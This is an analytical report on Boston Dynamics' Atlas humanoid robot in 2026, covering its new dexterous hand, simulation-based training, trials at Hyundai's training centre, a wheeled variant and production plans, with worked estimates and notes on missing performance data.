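Pressure sensors densely cover the fingertips and palm. They measure where and how hard an object presses, and detect whether the hand is holding anything. If a drill starts to tip forward, for example, the pressure shifts across the palm, and the controller can tighten the appropriate finger before the handle slides. Boston Dynamics has not published the number of sensing points or the smallest force they can detect. Press accounts of the October hand do not mention palm cameras, so it is unclear whether the company kept them.

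According to Gubailovsky, the company says the hand can withstand a load of more than 45 kg. The listed limit for lifting with one arm is lower, at 20 kg. The hand needs the margin because loads rise when the arm changes speed. If the arm is lowering a 20 kg part and brakes at a rate equal to gravity, the force on the hand briefly doubles to the weight of 40 kg. The 45 kg figure is also given without a grip, which matters because a hand could hold that much far more easily with its fingers hooked round a handle than by pinching a smooth plate.

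Gubailovsky adds that the company slightly reduced the gripping force because earlier versions were stronger than necessary and lower force makes the hand easier to control. The company may have done this by lowering the gear ratio, which would also help the controller sense force.

Boston Dynamics says the hand can withstand the repeated knocks of industrial work, but the press accounts give no number of grasps before failure. A video of a few successful grasps shows almost nothing about wear over millions of them. A robot that picked up one part every 20 seconds, day and night, would close its hand about 1.6 million times a year, or 4.7 million times over the three years of continuous running that Bollini expects from Atlas.

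### What the hand did with tools and small parts

In the video, Atlas picks up a drill bit, fits it into a power drill, grips the handle, presses the button and drills a hole in a piece of wood. This is a much better test than lifting a drill, because the robot has to line up the narrow bit with the chuck, then hold the tool steady with some digits while another works the button. When the bit cuts into the wood, the drill also twists back against the hand. If the torque is 3 newton-metres and the fingers hold the handle 10 cm from the axis of the bit, they have to resist a sideways force of about 30 newtons.

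In another scene, Atlas turns a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips. Fingers can turn a nut only part of the way before they have to regrip it. If each grip turns the nut 60 degrees, ten full turns take 60 grips, and a poor grip can tilt the nut and jam the thread. Atlas could sometimes avoid regripping by keeping one grip on the nut and spinning its wrist, since the prototype's wrists rotate continuously. That works only if the whole hand can line up with the bolt, which is often impossible inside a car. Final tightening needs a tool, because fingertips cannot supply the tens of newton-metres that many car bolts require.

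Atlas also spins a drumstick in its hand and moves two golf balls at once. Both tasks show control of an object that shifts between the fingers, though neither is factory work. The golf balls are a hard test because pushing one can also move the other.

Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) lists grinders as well as drills among the tools the hand can use. Grinding would test the hand's durability more than drilling a single hole, because a grinder vibrates continuously and throws off abrasive dust. N+1 reports Boston Dynamics' claim that the hand can hold a welding torch while pressing its controls.

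News coverage of the video gives no success rates, working speeds or number of attempts. It also leaves unclear which tasks Atlas performed autonomously and which, if any, a person controlled. This matters for assembly work because a robot whose hand has the joints and strength to tighten a nut under human control may not yet be able to do the job alone.

Boston Dynamics is training the hand partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. Hands are difficult to simulate because a small error in friction can change whether an object rolls, sticks or slips. Kim reports that the company therefore varies the friction, the motors' force, the shapes of objects and outside disturbances. Gubailovsky writes that the engineers designed the hand so that simulations of it would be accurate. Putting identical motors in the joints should help, because one good model of the motor serves all 13 joints and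 the simulation does not have to predict how long cables stretch. By early October the company had run its first experiments in transferring trained skills to the physical hand.

### Whether it is the January hand and whether customers will get it

Press reports compare the October hand with a previous generation that had three digits and seven degrees of freedom. That description fits the prototype's gripper, not the four-digit hand reported in January.

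| | Prototype's hand | Product version's hand, January 2026 | Hand shown in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, including thumb | 3 | 4, according to press reports | 4 |
| Degrees of freedom | 7 | Not published | 13 |
| Touch sensing | Fingertips | Fingers and palm | Fingertips and palm |
| Palm cameras | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stated load for one hand | Unknown | 20 kg, a limit for the robot | More than 45 kg, a limit for the hand |

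The January and October hands may well be the same design, or two versions of it. They have the same number of digits and similar touch sensing, and the robot's total of 56 degrees of freedom also suggests this. Two hands with 13 each account for 26, leaving 30 for the body. Six joints in each leg, seven in each arm, two in the neck and two at the waist would make 30. Boston Dynamics has confirmed the two in the neck, but the rest of this division is a guess based on earlier robots.

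If it is right, the company had already counted 13 joints per hand in its December 2025 specification sheet, and the total of 56 still holds. If the January hand had a different number, the new hand changes the total unless the body changed too. For example, replacing two 12-joint hands with 13-joint ones would raise the total to 58. Boston Dynamics has not published a revised total.

It is also unclear whether the robots intended for Hyundai and Google DeepMind in 2026 have this hand. Kim reports that Boston Dynamics simplified the structure for large-scale production, but the hand may not be in production yet. The company develops the hand entirely in-house, so it can revise the design without waiting for a supplier. If the new hand uses the same mechanical and electrical connections as the previous one, technicians could fit it to robots already at customers' sites. Those robots would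 then need retraining for tasks they had learned with the previous hand.

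## What the robot has done since its launch

The product version stood still at its unveiling on 5 January 2026. Boston Dynamics said that production would begin immediately at its Boston headquarters and that all its 2026 deliveries were already committed. Fleets were to go to Google DeepMind and to the RMAC, Hyundai's training centre in Georgia, "in the coming months". Other customers would have to wait until early 2027.

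### How many robots Boston Dynamics has made

Former employees told the news site Semafor that Boston Dynamics was making roughly four Atlas robots a month early in the year (Jones, 2026, *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*). At that rate it would make about 48 a year for Hyundai, Google DeepMind and its own laboratories.

Some of those robots may have been prototypes. Around the start of May, almost four months after the company announced immediate production, a spokesperson told Jones that it was "currently switching from the prototype to the production version of Atlas". Very few production robots may therefore have been made by then. The spokesperson also said that capacity was growing quickly, so the total for the year could be well above 48.

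The company's leadership changed during the same months. Robert Playter retired as chief executive in February, and the chief operating officer and chief strategy officer left after him. Aaron Saunders, by then chief technology officer, went to Google DeepMind. Former employees told Jones that the board had pushed executives out because the company's lead over its competitors was shrinking, and that it was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner. The spokesperson described the changes as preparation for mass production. According to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* (Pearl, 2026), Rohit Prasad, who had led AI development at Amazon, took over on 7 October.

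On 24 June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million conversion of a building in Waltham, near its headquarters, for research, training and manufacturing. It expects to move in gradually from mid-2027, too late to help with the robots promised for 2026. The announcement still describes Atlas as "currently in development", but the January announcement ended with the same standard description, so the company may not have updated it.

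Several Atlas robots were working at the RMAC by September. Neither Jones nor the autumn reports on the centre give a total for robots built or delivered, or mention whether Google DeepMind has received its fleet.

### Lifting a refrigerator

In May, Boston Dynamics released a video in which Atlas turns its torso 180 degrees, squats to pick up a small refrigerator and carries it to an engineer. *Training a humanoid robot for hard work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, explains how the company did this. The company used the product version of the robot and did the work within a few weeks of the January launch, so at least one working robot existed soon after the motionless one appeared in Las Vegas.

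The robot used older grippers instead of its newest hands. The company had relied on these grippers for a year and a half, and they were most likely the prototype's three-digit hands. If so, the robot had fewer than the 56 degrees of freedom on the specification sheet. It would have had 44, assuming 30 in the body, as the October hand suggests, and seven in each gripper.

#### The load compared with the specification sheet

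Rodriguez and colleagues trained the robot for loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), and it also moved a loaded refrigerator weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kg). The top of the training range was slightly above the 30 kg sustained capacity on the specification sheet, and the loaded refrigerator weighed at least 90% of the 50 kg instant capacity. They do not give the weight of the refrigerator in the video.

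The heaviest lift is good evidence that the instant figure is realistic, at least for a load held close to the body. If the refrigerator's centre of mass was 35 cm in front of the shoulders, a 45 kg load would produce 45 × 9.8 × 0.35 ≈ 154 newton-metres of torque, or 77 at each shoulder. A 30 kg part held 60 cm away produces 88 at each shoulder. Holding the refrigerator against the body may therefore strain the shoulders less than reaching into a rack with a lighter part, although the arms also have to squeeze the refrigerator to stop it slipping.

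Carrying one refrigerator across a laboratory does not test the sustained 30 kg figure, because it takes too little time for the motors to reach a steady temperature. In its January product post, Boston Dynamics wrote that Atlas could handle "repeated 30 kg (66 lbs) lifts with ease", so "sustained" appears to mean repeated lifting. A proper test would record the robot's motor temperatures while it moved 30 kg loads at a fixed pace for hours.

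#### How the robot learned the lift

The engineers began with a simple animation of the lift, because an animator could use Atlas's full range of motion. A person demonstrating the lift by teleoperation could not have turned at the waist as Atlas does.

Simulated robots then practised the lift by reinforcement learning. They scored well if they stayed close to the animation and kept the refrigerator in the right position in their grippers. The program also pushed and pulled the robots and the refrigerator, so the neural network learned to recover from disturbances.

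The program slightly varied the refrigerator's weight and position, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors between attempts. This technique, domain randomization, discourages a network from relying on details that may be wrong in the real world. If every simulated refrigerator weighed exactly 25 kg, the network could learn one fixed pattern of forces that failed at 30 kg. With varied weights, it has to learn to adjust to each one.

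The robot does this mainly by proprioception, the sense of its own body's position and effort. If a refrigerator is 20 kg heavier than expected and its centre is 35 cm in front of the hips, the extra weight adds about 69 newton-metres of torque at the hips. The joints lag behind their targets until the motors push harder, and the network can use that lag to estimate the weight. A camera cannot measure weight, and the refrigerator may block most of its view while the robot is holding it.

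According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the simulated robots practised for millions of hours. For CBS, 4,000 simulated robots practised jumping jacks. At normal speed, that many would need about three weeks to complete two million hours. The company says it can train a network one day and test it on a robot the next, so it must use more simulated robots, run them faster than real time, or spread the hours over many rounds of training.

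The heaviest refrigerator weighed over 40% more than the top of the training range, and the loose objects inside it shifted as the robot moved. Part sequencing also requires the robot to handle changing weight and shifting contents, because a container becomes lighter as the robot empties it and the parts inside can slide around.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit the robot's simple design for much of this, because the simulation has to model only two types of body actuator. They also confirm that the body's actuators can rotate without limit.

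#### How reliable the lift was

Rodriguez and colleagues write that the engineers got the robot to move the refrigerator "very consistently", but give no number of attempts or failures. TechRadar's *We have not seen the limits of what Atlas can do* reports that the robot performed the task perfectly by the time the team ran the program on real hardware, but the engineers describe testing on the robot, finding problems and returning to the simulation to fix them.

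The refrigerator lift also took longer to develop than the company wants. Boston Dynamics aims to train and deploy a new behaviour in as little as a day, and its engineers acknowledge that this one "wasn't quite that quick". In January, the company had told customers that they could adapt Atlas to their own application in less than a day. The lift is harder than many factory jobs, but it was a single movement with a single kind of object, and the engineers who developed it had built the robot's training system.

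### Training at the RMAC

Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that the RMAC began pilot operations in June and full operation on 22 September. The center is on the site of Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, where the prototype sorted roof racks in October 2025. Hyundai designed it to imitate a production area, so a robot can drop a part or stop halfway through a job without delaying any cars.

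Atlas is learning to prepare materials for the plant's logistics operations there and to sequence parts. Lee does not specify whether the robots are prototypes or product versions, but some are probably product versions, because Boston Dynamics had promised the centre a fleet of them in 2026.

The most detailed description of the work comes from a documentary that Boston Dynamics co-produced with Hyundai and Bloomberg's media studio and released on 30 September. According to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026), the centre has car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches. Atlas bends down in front of a car and lifts a wheel and tyre with both arms. It also carries parts from a workbench and moves around a vehicle alongside another Atlas.

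A wheel and tyre for an electric SUV typically weighs 20 to 30 kg, so this task is close to the lifting that Boston Dynamics wants to sell Atlas to do. The part is heavy, sits low and has to move away from the car before the worker can straighten up, which makes the task awkward for a person and suitable for Atlas. The Korea Daily does not report how many wheels the robot lifted or how long each one took.

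In the documentary, researchers stand next to the robots and watch their movements on monitors. In July, Mario Bollini had described a plan for Atlas to pause when anyone came within 2 m. Either the robots at the RMAC did not yet have this feature, or the researchers had switched it off so they could work close by. Trained staff can reasonably take that risk during development, but the scenes do not show that the robots are safe around ordinary factory workers.

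#### How much people control the robots

IT Home reported that trainers at the centre teleoperate Atlas to show it new tasks. A robot there may therefore be learning a job that it cannot yet do alone. Footage of a teleoperated robot looks much like footage of an autonomous one, and neither Lee nor The Korea Daily specifies which scenes show teleoperation.

Teleoperation helps explain why Hyundai wants a large centre. With more robots and trainers, Hyundai can record more demonstrations each day, using real parts, worn containers and changing light, which are hard to simulate. Boston Dynamics makes a similar argument in the documentary, comparing robots to language models, which improve with more data.

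Hyundai plans to make the centre about ten times larger. Lee reports that it will put up a separate building for this in 2027, while WardsAuto reports, from a Hyundai investor day, that the expansion will happen by the end of 2026. Only weeks of 2026 remain, so Lee's date looks more likely.

### Atlas on wheels

On 9 November, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas with wheels instead of feet. The robot dashes sideways, balances on one wheel and lifts itself off the floor before accelerating forward. It also jumps, spins 360 degrees and lands, a move it completed on the first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026).

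The engineers fitted wheels to place greater demands on the motors and balance software. A knee motor repeatedly slows down and reverses as the knee bends and straightens with each step, whereas a wheel motor has to keep turning. At 3 metres per second, wheels with a radius of 10 cm would turn nearly five times a second. Accelerating a 90 kg robot at 3 metres per second squared takes 270 newtons. Supplying that force at a speed of 3 metres per second requires about 810 watts, two and a half times the 325 watts that Atlas may average in ordinary work.

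Balancing on wheels is harder than balancing on feet because a wheel rolls away when the robot pushes forward or backward on it, while a foot grips the floor in every direction. To stay up, the robot has to drive its wheels under its centre of mass, as a person does on a unicycle. It must do this as soon as it lands from the jump. A jump 30 cm high lasts about half a second, so the robot has to spin at about two turns a second to complete a full turn. It has to build up that spin before it leaves the floor and stop it when it lands.

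The engineers again trained the robot with reinforcement learning in simulation. Andy Wu, a controls engineer, was pleasantly surprised that this training led it to roll on the wheels during the sideways dash. As with the refrigerator, the physical robot could do what its simulated copies had learned, which suggests that the company's models of the robot's motors are accurate even at high speed and load.

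The Korea Times does not say which version of Atlas the engineers modified or whether the wheels used the robot's ordinary actuators. It also omits the top speed, motor temperatures and number of attempts at the other moves. Boston Dynamics calls the robot an experimental research platform and has no plans to sell it.

The experiment also does not show whether wheels would work better in a factory, because this robot still balances on two legs and lacks the broad base of a normal wheeled factory robot.

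### The agreement with GlobalFoundries

Boston Dynamics announced on 17 November that it would test Atlas with GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. This will be the first trial of Atlas outside the car industry, according to The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026).

GlobalFoundries has not started testing Atlas. The text of the Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) and Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (25 November 2026) both give early 2027 as the starting date. However, the Korea Daily's headline reads "Deployed to Semiconductor Factory", and a photo caption in the article describes testing as under way. The confusion probably arose because the agreement also covers Spot, the four-legged inspection robot, which GlobalFoundries has used for over four years.

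Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries have not named the tasks Atlas will try. Engineers will first look for jobs the robot could do and work out what the factory would have to change, then start training it. The agreement is therefore at an earlier stage than the work with Hyundai, which had picked part sequencing before its first factory test.

Machines in the cleanrooms where chips are made have to shed very few particles, because a single speck of dust can ruin a circuit. The specification sheet does not address this requirement. The robot's IP67 rating measures how well it keeps dust out, not how much its joints, padding and feet give off. Shedding would matter less in the subfab, the utility space that houses pumps and other supporting equipment. Spot already works in a subfab in Singapore.

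#### Spot's results and the missing results for Atlas

The Korea Daily reports that two Spots have travelled about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections in the Singapore subfab since April, with a mission success rate of 99%. Each robot has averaged about 2 km and 200 inspections a day. Spot's success rate does not indicate how well Atlas will perform, because photographing a gauge is much easier than picking up a part and putting it in the right slot.

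The accounts of Atlas's work in 2026 contain no comparable figures. Lee and The Korea Daily give no success rate, working speed, number of failures or hours worked for the robots at the RMAC. Rodriguez and colleagues give none of these for the refrigerator lift either, though they use the word "consistently". The only performance results reported are the weight of the heaviest refrigerator and one spinning jump that succeeded on the first attempt, possibly by a robot other than the product version.

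Two Spots produced useful statistics in about seven months, so a few robots would be enough to produce them. The RMAC had been running for nearly six months by early December, including its pilot phase, and Hyundai must know how often its robots fail there. Hyundai may consider early results misleading, since a robot that is still learning will fail often. But Aya Durbin, who directs the Atlas product, told the Association for Advancing Automation in June that the real test is reliable performance and a return on investment in industry, not an impressive demonstration. Buyers cannot judge reliability or return on investment without knowing how often the robots fail.

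### Plans for 2027 to 2030

Hyundai and Boston Dynamics have announced dates for most of their next steps, but several details are still open.

| Plan | Date | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas tests at GlobalFoundries | Early 2027 | The tasks |
| More customers for Atlas | Early 2027 | Their names and the number of robots |
| Part sequencing at Hyundai's Georgia plant | 2028 | The number of robots |
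| American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year | 2028 | The site and the share that will be humanoids |
| About 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants | Over the next few years | The delivery schedule |
| Parts assembly | By 2030 | The parts and the stations on the line |

Hyundai had almost certainly not built the robot factory by 1 October, although The Korea Daily reported that day that it had. Nine days earlier, Lee had quoted a Hyundai official who called the factory a plan. WardsAuto reports that José Muñoz, Hyundai's chief executive, told investors the company had not settled on a site.

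The planned 30,000 robots a year may not all be humanoids. Pearl writes that they will be, with 25,000 for Hyundai and Kia and 5,000 for other buyers, but WardsAuto reports that the total includes other Boston Dynamics robots. If half were Spots and Stretches, making 25,000 Atlas robots would take 20 months instead of 10.

Muñoz also said that customers had guaranteed orders for the factory's first 25,000 robots. That number matches Hyundai's plan for its group's plants, so the main customer is probably Hyundai, which bought SoftBank's remaining shares in Boston Dynamics in July and now owns the whole company. A guaranteed order from the owner helps justify building a factory, but it does not show that an independent buyer would find the robot worth its price.

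Making 30,000 robots a year would mean producing 2,500 a month, about 625 times the rate that the former employees described. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, production would have to double roughly every three and a half months from spring 2026. A new factory can raise output in one large step, but it needs a stable design, and Hyundai Mobis does not expect to supply actuators until 2028. The Korea Daily reports that Boston Dynamics cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80% as it turned the prototype into a product, but does not name the components or give their prices.

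Hyundai plans to have Atlas start sequencing parts at its Georgia plant in 2028, more than two years after the prototype first tried the task there, and start assembly work by 2030. Lee reports that Boston Dynamics then wants to move Atlas gradually into other jobs that involve repetitive movements and heavy components.
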